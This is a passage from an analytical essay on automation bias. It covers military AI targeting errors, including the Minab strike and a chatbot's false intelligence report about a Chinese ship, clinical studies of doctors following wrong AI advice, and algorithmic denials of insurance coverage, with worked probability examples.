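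(1−*s*) + *s*(1−*c*)ⁿ

Suppose five reviewers each recognise 60% of the errors that the evidence reveals. If the evidence reveals every error, together they miss only about 1% of wrong targets. If it reveals 30%, they miss about 70%, and adding more reviewers cannot bring the figure below 70%. One such reviewer whose evidence reveals 80% of errors misses 52%, which is better than five reviewers whose evidence reveals 30%.

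At Minab, *s* was probably low for anyone who read the record without looking at the site. A lawyer who asked whether an IRGC facility was a lawful target would have got the right answer without checking whether the site was one. According to The Decoder, the New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old. The fence was already there when the images were taken, so even they should have given an imagery specialist some reason for doubt. But Albergotti's sources said that a reviewer who did not compare recent photographs with older ones would have had little reason to question the label.

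The formula also assumes that reviewers do not influence each other. But a commander who sees that lawyers and imagery specialists have approved a target may reasonably feel more confident, even though they all relied on the same label. The air-threat adviser on the Vincennes made a similar mistake when he accepted his colleagues' reports that the aircraft was descending. A commander should treat five signatures that all depend on one database entry as a single piece of evidence.

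### More AI to check the intelligence

The main reported fix adds more AI to Central Command's targeting process. After the strike, Palantir built new tools for Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for anything that would disqualify the target, and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. Some targeting experts want software to check targets against public services such as Google Maps and a person to investigate any mismatch.

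Such a tool provides an independent check only if it uses evidence beyond the records already in Maven. If it rereads those records, it can find only contradictions among them, and the 2019 note about the school was in a tool with no link to the target database. In the formula, this adds another reviewer but doesn't change *s*. A tool that obtains a new satellite image or consults a public map raises *s* because it can contradict the record. The published descriptions of Palantir's tools don't make clear whether they reread existing records or gather new evidence.

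A check is also not independent if the software that recommends targets and the software that checks them are both designed to treat the database label as reliable, because both will probably accept a false label. Public maps can be out of date, and an enemy who knows that the military consults them can mark a barracks as a clinic. A mismatch between a public map and the database is therefore a reason to examine the site before deciding whether to remove it from the target list.

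A useful checking tool can still let more errors through if it makes its users less careful. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of wrong targets on their own. The military then installs a tool that catches half of the wrong targets, and the reviewers relax and catch only 10% of the rest. The share of wrong targets missed rises from 40% to 45%. Central Command could test for this by feeding in old records of sites it knows have changed, and measuring how many the tool and the staff catch separately and together. It should also count how many valid targets the tool flags. If the tool flags most of them, officers in a hurry will be tempted to bypass it, as they reportedly did with the earlier alerts.

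Bloomberg reported that Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, and that nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site. In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the department had lost civilian-protection staff and systems. A reviewer in such a team starts by asking who might be at the site, while a targeting officer is likely to ask whether the site is still worth hitting, so the reviewer is less likely to repeat the officer's assumption. Central Command had lost most of this separate human check before it gained another automated one. A full team might still not have saved the school, because ten people dividing 1,000 targets would have had 100 each and would also have needed recent images.

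### Maven's earlier record in Somalia

The Minab strike alone cannot show how often AI-assisted targeting fails. There is a longer record, although much of it is secret. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the casualty-recording group Airwars, examined Maven's early use in Somalia. It found that civilian harm increased when the military introduced AI into its targeting there, and found no evidence that AI had reduced harm.

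The investigation relies on dates because the Pentagon still classifies which strikes used Maven. Outsiders can compare the periods before and after the software arrived, but not the strikes that used it with those that did not. Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* reports that the software reached both Baledogle airbase in Somalia and the war in Iraq and Syria in December 2017. Its developers had first trained it on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia.

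This is a serious limit because other things changed at about the same time. In March 2017 President Trump loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia, and the number of strikes rose. If strikes doubled and each did as much harm as before, total harm would double even if Maven made no difference. Dividing harm by the number of strikes would remove that effect, but not the effect of looser rules on whom the military attacked. It could also hide part of Maven's influence, since software that finds targets faster may lead to more strikes. Researchers also struggle to confirm deaths in areas that the insurgent group al-Shabaab controls.

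The study therefore does not show that Maven caused the increase. It is better evidence against the claim that AI had already made American strikes safer for civilians, since if that were true, there should be some sign of improvement. The Pentagon could allow a much more direct test of both claims by releasing the list of strikes in which Maven played a part, or by letting an auditor see it.

Shabibi also describes one strike in Syria in which Maven's role is known. During the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, the software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, a survivor, told the American broadcaster NPR that he and his two friends were farm labourers on their way home. Both friends died and he lost an arm. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.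 If he was telling the truth, the software correctly detected a vehicle and the error was to treat its passengers as a threat, so a test that scored Maven only on detecting vehicles would count the detection as a success.

### A chatbot's claim in a standard format

The case of the Chinese ship comes from a single CNN report, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). The many other articles about the case repeat CNN's account, which relies on four unnamed sources. The Pentagon and the special operations command involved did not respond to CNN's requests for comment.

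Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the cargo manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The intelligence had come from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

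Military officials treated the document as ordinary intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the report more closely. They discovered that an analyst had prepared it with AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, so they called off the operation. One source said the false report "almost started a war", a judgement about how China might have reacted. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

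The format mattered because it normally indicates what work went into a document. A commander who receives a standard intelligence report may assume that a trained analyst has compared the sources and considered other explanations. Suppose that 95% of such reports have been right in the past, largely because analysts did that work, and that a chatbot's unchecked identifications of cargo are right 70% of the time. If software puts one of those identifications into the usual format, a commander who cannot tell the difference will trust it as much as she trusts an analyst's report. Her trust was well calibrated for the old reports, but someone has changed how they are made without telling her.

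The second use of AI added no evidence. Combining public and secret sources didn't necessarily corroborate the claim either, because readers saw one conclusion that the chatbot had drawn from both. If neither set of sources independently identified the cargo as nuclear, the claim rested on a single inference by the chatbot.

The claim also needed strong evidence because few ships carry nuclear weapons components. If one manifest in 1,000 hid such a cargo, and a chatbot caught 99% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the others, only about 9% of its alarms would be correct. The analyst may have had other reasons to suspect this ship, which would raise that figure. The Patriot software had the same problem over Iraq, where real threats were rare.

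### What an intelligence report should disclose

American intelligence agencies already have rules that address much of this. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Director of National Intelligence revised in 2015, sets standards for written analysis. Analysts must describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods, and explain what makes a judgement uncertain. They must also separate the underlying information from their assumptions and conclusions, and consider alternative explanations where appropriate.

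The directive also standardises the words for probability. For example, "likely" means 55% to 80%, and "almost certain" means 95% to 99%. Confidence is separate from probability and describes how good the basis for a judgement is. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence. An analyst could think it likely that a ship carries a certain material but have low confidence in that judgement because it depends on one unconfirmed identification.

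A report on the Chinese ship that followed these standards would have given the manifest's description of the cargo. It would have said that a chatbot had interpreted that description as a nuclear component, and whether anyone who knew about such components agreed. It would also have mentioned any ordinary industrial uses for the material. An officer reading this could have asked a specialist before any aircraft took off. The directive does not need a clause on AI for this, because a chatbot that interprets a manifest is part of the method.

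It is unclear whether the directive applied to this document, because it covers analytic products, while other rules govern reports that pass on raw information, and CNN did not specify which kind this was. Officials told CNN that no single set of rules governs how the military and intelligence agencies must verify AI-generated information before they act on it. Existing standards can help only if an analyst follows them, and a chatbot can make a report look as if one did. It can write "likely" or "we assess with moderate confidence" because such phrases are common in intelligence reports, even if nobody has estimated a probability or examined the sources.

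Labeling reports only as "prepared with AI" could lead officers to dismiss correct reports along with false ones. A useful disclosure would specify what the AI did. If the AI identified the ship's cargo, an error would make the whole report false, while correcting the grammar of a sound assessment would hardly affect its reliability.

### An old fact and a new invention

The two errors need different checks. The Minab record was false because the site had changed after the record was made. An officer who traced the classification to its origin would have found a real compound, real photographs and a sound decision to call the site military, all of which would have reassured him. He could have found the error only by comparing the record with the site as it was in 2026.

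The claim about the ship was new, so a rule that analysts must refresh old intelligence would not have stopped the report. The right test was to trace the claim to its sources, which were a chatbot's answer and a manifest that could not support it. But a rule that analysts must disclose any use of AI would not have corrected the classification of the school.

The errors can also combine. A language model that summarises a target file with an outdated label will probably repeat the label in fluent prose that sounds current, and the summary will carry the date it was written. The reader may then mistake a claim from 2013 for a finding from this week. Maven uses language models to summarise documents, but nobody has reported that this error occurred at Minab. Showing the date of the oldest fact on which a summary's conclusion depends would reduce the danger.

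The officials who stopped the boarding were in a better position to catch an error than the reviewers of the Minab target. They were considering one ship, and the possible consequences of seizing a Chinese vessel gave them reason to be careful. The school was one entry among more than 1,000, and to anyone who believed the label, striking it looked like a routine attack on a military base. Even so, the officials examined the report only after aircraft had taken off, and CNN's sources have not explained what prompted them to do so. If a standing procedure required the check, other commands could adopt it and carry it out earlier, but if one officer happened to be suspicious, the military cannot count on someone catching the next false report.

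## Clinicians given wrong AI advice in controlled studies

Medical researchers can measure how often reviewers catch an error, which a single incident like the near-boarding of the Chinese ship cannot show. They choose cases whose answers they know, give clinicians wrong advice, and count how many follow it. Unlike the students and cadets in the targeting experiments, most participants in these studies were qualified professionals judging the kind of case they see at work. But most of the cases were simulated, so no patient's care depended on those answers.

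### Ten right suggestions, then twelve wrong ones

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms. The radiologists rated each one on BI-RADS, a standard scale that runs from normal or benign findings in the low categories to suspected cancer in the high ones. Each image came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The group sizes in the table come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the society that published the study.

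| Experience | Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong | Combined, for the last 40 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderate | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column assumes that the two rates hold for the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions in the second set. A reader who copied every suggestion would have scored 70%, so only the five most experienced radiologists scored higher than the supposed AI, and only slightly.

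The ten correct suggestions at the start gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. A system that is right 70% of the time has only about a 3% chance of getting ten cases in a row right. Someone who initially considered every accuracy rate from 0% to 100% equally likely would estimate the system's accuracy at about 92% after such a run. A radiologist who recognised that all ten were right could therefore have trusted the system as much as the evidence justified, but the researchers had made that evidence misleading. Holbrook's participants, by contrast, deferred to a robot without seeing any evidence of its accuracy. A hospital could unintentionally mislead its staff in the same way as the researchers did, for example by introducing a system on easy cases.

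Inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from about 80% with right suggestions to 20% with wrong ones, but without a figure for unaided reading, this difference doesn't show how much harm the wrong suggestions did. If these readers would have rated 55% of the images correctly on their own, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 35 points and right ones raised it by 25. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), another simulated study, compared 223 health professionals' accuracy with a baseline. It reports that wrong AI advice pushed accuracy well below the baseline, while right advice made a correct decision ten times as probable. The tenfold figure is probably an odds ratio, since a probability can rise tenfold only if it starts at 10% or less. If clinicians were right half the time unaided, a tenfold increase in the odds would mean that they were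 right 91% of the time with good advice.

The radiologists in Dratsch's study also overrode correct suggestions. Their false override rate, the share of correct suggestions where they gave a different rating, was 18% to 20%. If the most experienced group behaved the same way with a system that was right 95% of the time, they would reject about 17 correct suggestions in every 100 cases and fail to correct about three wrong ones. They would probably defer more to such a system, though, and some of the disagreements may have been between neighbouring categories.

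In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of this research, Sánchez (2026) explains that the figures do not transfer directly to practice because the system was simulated, its error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and readers' mistakes did not affect patients. Sánchez concludes that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but the size of the effect in routine screening is unknown. In a large Swedish screening trial, AI support increased the number of cancers found.

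### Experience and missing alerts

Experience protected doctors much better in a newer experiment. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. Some estimates fitted the case, while misleading ones were off by 33 to 80 percentage points. Residents in their first three years chose the right management, such as a biopsy or routine screening, in 77.3% of cases when the estimate fitted and 45.3% when it was misleading. Residents in their fourth and fifth years were right about 90% of the time with either. In the cancer cases, the junior residents' accuracy fell from 92% with fitting estimates to 48% with misleading ones.

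Fourth-year residents resisted bad advice when radiologists with more than 15 years' experience did not, but the residents had an easier check to make. They had written descriptions of what the images showed, the wrong estimates were far off, and they had not first seen a run of right answers that could build trust. The senior residents could tell good advice from bad, with a median confidence of 1 out of 5 in the misleading estimates and 5 in the sound ones. The juniors gave the misleading estimates a 3. Similarly, the military cadets who were better at identifying aircraft were less easily misled than the public. The residents' study had only ten people in each group and used cases written by a chatbot, so it cannot show that senior doctors are safe from automation bias.

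An AI's failure to mark a problem can also mislead clinicians. In an eye-tracking study by Chen and colleagues, described in Diagnostic Imaging (2026), breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI. The AI had missed the cancer in 14 of them. In those cases, the readers found a median of 71% of the cancers without AI (about ten of the 14) and 39% with it (five or six). The readers also paused on slightly fewer points of the image per second when the AI had marked nothing (0.44 against 0.47).

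These are errors of omission, and the evidence for them is stronger than Dratsch's because the study compared aided with unaided reading. But Sánchez notes that only ten readers took part and that the researchers deliberately chose many cases on which the AI was wrong. In ordinary screening, cancers are rare and those the AI misses are rarer, so when it marks nothing it is nearly always right. A reader could easily learn from this to search less carefully, and she might not find out for years that she had missed a cancer.

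### A biased model and its explanations

Developers often suggest that an AI system should show its reasons so that users can spot bad ones. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. According to The Hospitalist, the participants read nine vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. For some patients, they also saw an AI model's prediction. Explanations accompanied the predictions for 226 participants but not for the other 231. The explanations were image-based, so a clinician could in principle have noticed that the model was relying on the wrong thing.

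Some of the predictions came from a systematically biased model, one that made the same kind of mistake on the same kind of patient. Such a model might diagnose heart failure whenever a patient is obese. Jabbour and colleagues found that a standard model's predictions, shown with explanations, raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over their baseline, while biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points. Explanations did not significantly reduce this loss of accuracy.

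The two figures suggest that a model would improve average accuracy as long as the bias affected fewer than roughly 28% of patients, since 4.4 is 28% of the sum of 4.4 and 11.3. If the bias affected one patient in ten, overall accuracy would rise by about 2.8 points, and a hospital that measured only overall accuracy would count the system as a success. But the affected patients, who might all be old or all be obese, would receive worse diagnoses than they would have without the model. Whether the gain to other patients justifies this harm is a question of fairness.

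### Wrong advice from language models

A language model can explain its diagnosis in fluent prose, which may make its advice harder to doubt than a number or a coloured patch on an X-ray. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) designed a randomised trial to measure automation bias in physicians who use ChatGPT-4o. They reported the results in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

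The trial enrolled 44 physicians, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in how AI works and where it fails. Each worked through six written cases and was free to consult or ignore the model's suggestions. One group received the suggestions unaltered. For the second group, the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases. The second group reasoned less accurately than the first.

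As in Dratsch's experiment, no group worked without AI, so the difference combines the harm from bad suggestions with the loss of good ones on the same cases. Sánchez adds that there was no untrained group. Twenty hours of training therefore did not make these physicians immune to bad suggestions, but it may still have helped them, and only a comparison with untrained colleagues could show by how much. Sheikh and Alizai, who had also worked on Qazi's trial, and their co-authors tested a remedy for automation bias in a 2026 trial with the same number of vignettes. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians advice from ChatGPT-5.1.

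Most of these trials use written cases, in which someone has already decided which facts to include. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) is more realistic, because the software made suggestions while doctors were still questioning a simulated patient, and it also reported a sign of over-reliance. The AI label may not be the main cause of over-reliance. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

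In *From model failure to system harm*, Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026) report that reviewers examined 1,469 consultations with real patients at 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya and found an actively harmful recommendation from a language model in 115 of them. Of these recommendations, 67 appeared in the final notes. If clinicians rejected the other 48, they caught about 42% of the harmful recommendations. But the reviewers also judged that a risk already present had been fully removed in 118 consultations.

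More risks were removed (118) than harmful recommendations accepted (67), which favours the system, but these counts don't measure how serious each was. A later randomised trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days and no serious adverse events that the researchers attributed to the system. However, two weeks of follow-up would not reveal a missed cancer, and an average over thousands of patients can hide rare serious errors.

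### Good advice that clinicians did not use

Some clinicians gain little from advice that is better than their own judgement. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose difficult written cases using their usual reference sources, with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, and the adjusted difference could plausibly have been anywhere from a 4-point loss to an 8-point gain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians would have gained far more by copying its answers.

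This may be algorithm aversion. Goh and colleagues suggest that physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. They also suggest that some may have prompted the model badly and so never received good advice to reject. The trial did not measure which of these happened, so it cannot show that aversion was the cause. The paper on the simulated consultations mentions a later trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance, and other work that suggests larger gains when physicians receive training or when the model is part of a joint diagnostic process.

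The ScreenTrustCAD breast screening trial, led by researchers at Sweden's Karolinska Institute, added AI to the radiologists who read each mammogram. A panel of radiologists then discussed the suspicious cases, with the AI's advice available to them, and decided whom to recall for further tests. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that they recalled a smaller share of the women flagged by the AI than of those flagged by a radiologist. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, reports that cancer was nevertheless more common among the recalled women whom the AI had flagged. The researchers infer that the panel relied less on the AI than on colleagues, and that the trial may therefore understate what the AI could do.

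The two facts do not prove that the panel neglected good advice, though that is a plausible reading. Suppose the AI flags 100 women, of whom five have obvious cancers and most of the others have harmless marks that any radiologist would recognise. The panel recalls ten and finds all five cancers, a yield of 50%. A radiologist flags another 100 women, whose images are all hard to read, and five of them have cancer. The panel recalls 40 and finds all five, a yield of 12.5%. It has recalled fewer of the women flagged by the AI and found cancer in a larger share of those it recalled, but it has missed no cancers in either group. To establish neglect, researchers would have to follow the women whom the panel did not recall and compare how many in each group later turned out to have cancer.

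Sebin and Karaman Sebin also cite a 2026 meta-analysis of clinicians working with language models, which found possible benefits that depended on the task, with substantial uncertainty across outcomes. Such results would make sense if clinicians sometimes follow bad advice and sometimes ignore good advice. A trial that reports only average accuracy cannot separate these two errors, and a hospital that saw no improvement would not know whether to encourage its doctors to rely on the model more or less.

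### Skill after routine use

A reviewer needs her own skill to catch a system's mistakes, and using the system may weaken that skill. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for this effect at four Polish clinics. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancers. The clinics introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. Because the clinics were also taking part in a trial, the software switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before the software arrived with examinations done without it in the three months after.

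The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the software was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. Fortune (2025) reports that Romańczyk was surprised by the drop and thought over-reliance on AI was partly responsible.

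This was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have changed. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The association remained after adjusting for age and sex. An increase in workload is harder to rule out. The study includes 795 examinations from before the software arrived and 1,382 from after, counting those done with AI but excluding the first 100 at each clinic after its arrival. If the same doctors were doing at least 74% more examinations in a similar time, they may have been more rushed, which would lower detection whether or not they had used AI.

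It is also unclear how much harm the missed adenomas would have done. Doctors found almost the same number of advanced adenomas, the type most likely to become cancer, in both periods (0.062 and 0.063 per examination). But these were so rare that the study could not rule out a rise or fall of about half.

Even if the drop was real, the doctors may not have lost a skill. van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title, call it skill reallocation. They suggest that doctors who expect the software to spot growths may pay less attention to that task and more to others, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. This would be dangerous only when the software fails or is off. Three months is also a short time for doctors with decades of experience to lose an ability, though it is long enough to change a habit. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*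 draws a reassuring conclusion from a different study of AI-assisted colonoscopy.

In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues say they meant their study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter. They also point out that across 20 randomised trials, AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 points compared with doctors working without it. If some of those doctors had become less watchful from using AI before, the trials overstated its benefit. In the extreme case that all of them had lost 6 points this way, the true gain would be about 2 points.

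### Triage and withdrawal of treatment

An intensive-care doctor deciding which of two patients gets the last bed needs to know how likely each is to survive. The studies of diagnosis are directly relevant to that estimate because it is also a prediction, and there is little reason to think doctors would resist a wrong one better. They would often be under more time pressure and less able to check it, since doctors cannot tell from a scan or a chart whether a patient will be alive in a month.

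Wrong predictions are particularly hard to discover when they lead doctors to stop treatment. Suppose a model predicts that 100 patients will die whatever the hospital does, but ten of them would survive with treatment. Doctors accept the prediction for 80 patients, including eight of those ten, and withdraw life support. All 80 die. The other 20 receive treatment and two survive. The hospital records 98 deaths, so the model appears to be 98% accurate when it was 90% accurate. The model appears more accurate as doctors accept more of its predictions. The Israeli army's reported practice of recording people as terrorists because an algorithm had marked them would also make the algorithm appear more accurate than it was.

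The choice between the two patients also depends on how to weigh need against the chance of survival. No later test can settle that, so an experimenter cannot plant a wrong answer, as Dratsch did, and can measure only whether the advice changes what doctors do. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* measured this in 86 intensive-care doctors, who chose doses of two drugs for a series of patients. AI suggestions shifted their prescriptions significantly, and adding an explanation did not increase the shift. Neither the doctors' attitudes to AI nor their clinical experience predicted how they responded, and how useful they found the explanations did not match the effect on their prescriptions.

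*AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions* (2026) comes closer to a moral question than drug dosing does, because it covers AI-supported decisions in intensive care, triage and cancer treatment. But the clinicians were evaluating those decisions, so the study does not show how far a bad recommendation would have changed their own.

In a study by Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, junior residents' accuracy fell when the AI estimate was misleading, by 19 points on how suspicious the findings were and by 32 points on what to do about them. Advice may therefore affect doctors' choice of action more than their interpretation of the findings. However, the two tasks used different scales, and the residents' ratings of the findings were poor to begin with.

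Experience may also protect clinicians less against wrong advice in moral choices than in diagnosis. A radiologist can learn from biopsies which of her suspicions were right and which AI suggestions she should have rejected. A doctor who has allocated beds for 20 years has seen how her patients fared, but she has had no similar check on whether she should have given need more weight. She may come to trust an AI system because it usually agrees with her, even if they agree because they share a bias.

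Clinicians can also do harm by dismissing correct advice. If a doctor dismisses a model's correct prediction that a patient cannot recover, the patient may spend his last three weeks on a ventilator while someone else waits for the bed. The record would show that the hospital had tried everything, but not that the doctor had dismissed the prediction.

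## Algorithms that decide what care an insurer pays for

Health insurers also act on predictions about patients, such as how many days of nursing care someone will need after breaking a hip. The person who reviews the prediction works for the insurer, which would pay for the care. Most of the public evidence comes from Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to Medicare, the US federal insurance programme for people aged 65 and over. The government pays a Medicare Advantage insurer a fixed amount per member, so the insurer keeps more money if it pays for less care. Insurers control spending partly through prior authorisation, which requires patients or their doctors to get approval before treatment.

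### How a forecast can become a limit

nH Predict is a tool made by naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group's subsidiary Optum bought in 2020. It forecasts how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital, for example in a skilled nursing facility, which provides short-term nursing and therapy. According to the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, the tool compares the patient with a database of about six million others and estimates the number of days.

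The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) describes a patient who entered a nursing facility in June 2019. A naviHealth document projected 16.6 days of care, based on "similar patients". The patient's lawyer said naviHealth refused further coverage on the 17th day.

A forecast that is right on average can still be a bad limit on coverage. Suppose ten similar patients need 8, 10, 12, 14, 16, 17, 19, 21, 23 and 26 days of care. Their average is 16.6 days, but an insurer that stopped paying after day 17 would cut off four of them, one of them nine days early. If the shortened stays then entered the database used for forecasts, the average would fall to 14.5 days, and the next patients would get a lower forecast although nobody was recovering faster.

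This can happen even if the tool denies nothing, as long as employees treat its forecast as the date when care should end. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* summarises an investigation by the health news site STAT, which reported that managers set clinical staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected days. For a forecast of 16.6 days, 1% is about four hours. If the goal applied to an employee's average across many patients, she could extend one patient's stay only by shortening another's. According to Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, the lawsuit alleges that the company disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from the model, whether or not patients needed more care. An employee in that position might follow the forecast without trusting it, like the doctors who follow NarxCare to protect their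 licences.

### The lawsuit

The families of two dead patients, Gene Lokken and Dale Tetzloff, sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. Lokken was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle. UnitedHealth's insurance arm, UnitedHealthcare, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died. The families allege that the company used an algorithm called nH Predict in place of medical professionals and knew that it was usually wrong.

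A naviHealth spokesman told CBS News (*UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage*) that the tool was a guide to the care a patient might need and did not make coverage decisions. He said those decisions followed Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan, and that the lawsuit had no merit. His description of the tool's formal role could be accurate even if the allegations about staff are true, because a forecast with no formal authority can still determine decisions if employees lose their jobs for departing from it. Internal targets, disciplinary records and figures on how often employees approved longer stays would help show whether this happened.

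The families may now obtain some of those documents. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim let two contract claims proceed, both about how UnitedHealthcare had described its claims process to members. On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge wholly or partly granted six of the families' seven categories of document requests, according to Becker's report *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. In August the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that regulators have approved. The families object in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026) that the deadline for such changes had passed more than a year earlier. Neither ruling decided whether the allegations are true. Even a verdict for the families might establish only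 that UnitedHealthcare broke its promises to members, which would leave open how often nH Predict was wrong.

### What the Senate inquiry found

The Senate inquiry drew on more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. Its report, by the subcommittee's Democratic majority staff, shows how often each insurer initially refused requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility.

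| Insurer | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| Humana | 7.1% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 6.3% |
| CVS | 18.8% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 19.7% |

UnitedHealthcare's refusals rose from about 3,000 to about 34,000 a year. The company moved this work to naviHealth during 2021, and refusals rose most sharply in 2022, the first full year after the move. But its refusal rate had already tripled by 2020. Humana had contracted with naviHealth since 2017 without a similar rise, and CVS refused the largest share throughout. The figures therefore do not show how much of the increase nH Predict caused. They also cover admissions, while the lawsuit is mainly about ending stays that had already begun. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the tool did not make admission decisions, although a 2022 company presentation said that staff completed nH Predict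 "to determine optimal" placement.

The inquiry's evidence about other software is more direct. In 2021 UnitedHealthcare tested a model that approved some requests automatically and sent the rest to staff. Committee minutes recorded faster reviews and more denials, and attributed the denials to reviewers finding contrary evidence that the original review had missed. If so, the software helped staff catch unjustified requests. But reviewers may also have become more willing to deny requests the model had not approved. UnitedHealthcare could have checked this by asking doctors who did not know the model's output to judge the same files.

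All three insurers told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that their software could only approve requests, and that people made every final denial on medical grounds. This safeguard is weaker than it sounds, because a reviewer who receives only the requests the software did not approve may treat that as a reason to deny them. CVS acknowledged that its reviewers could see the output of its predictive tools but said it did not direct them to look at it.

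Software that only approves requests also needs a threshold for doing so. CVS documents show that in 2019 the company tested one model at two settings, called "Maximize savings" and "Maximize auto-approvals". It counted an automatic approval as a mistake if its staff thought the request should have been denied, even if the staff were wrong. The mistake rate was 1.5% at the first setting and 2.1% at the second. Across nearly half a million Medicare Advantage requests, the difference meant more than $8 million in extra medical costs, enough to turn a projected net saving of $3.6 million into a loss of over $400,000. CVS did not use the model for real decisions until 2023, and then only for skilled nursing.

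### What successful appeals prove

The lawsuit's best-known claim is that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. HEALTH CARE un-covered explains that this is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, patients would appeal 20 out of 10,000 denials and win 18, which is almost no evidence of how many of the other 9,980 were wrong.

*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the US health department's inspector general, provides better figures. In June 2024, 19 insurers refused 12% of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95% of the refusals that were appealed. For appealed refusals by naviHealth, the reversal rate was 97%. Appeals were therefore much more common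 than alleged in the lawsuit, at least for admissions, but still unusual.

Out of 1,000 such refusals, patients would appeal 180 and win 171. Suppose that every reversal corrected an error and that the other nine refusals were right. If *u* is the share of the 820 unappealed refusals that were wrong, the error rate for all 1,000 is

0.171 + 0.82*u*

The error rate across all refusals is 17% if none of the unappealed refusals were wrong, 42% if 30% were, and 99% if all of them were. It equals the 95% reversal rate only if unappealed refusals were wrong as often as appealed ones, which there is little reason to expect. Families may appeal mainly when a refusal is clearly mistaken, in which case unappealed refusals would be wrong less often. But the patients most in need of care may be too ill or confused to appeal, which would leave some of the worst errors unappealed.

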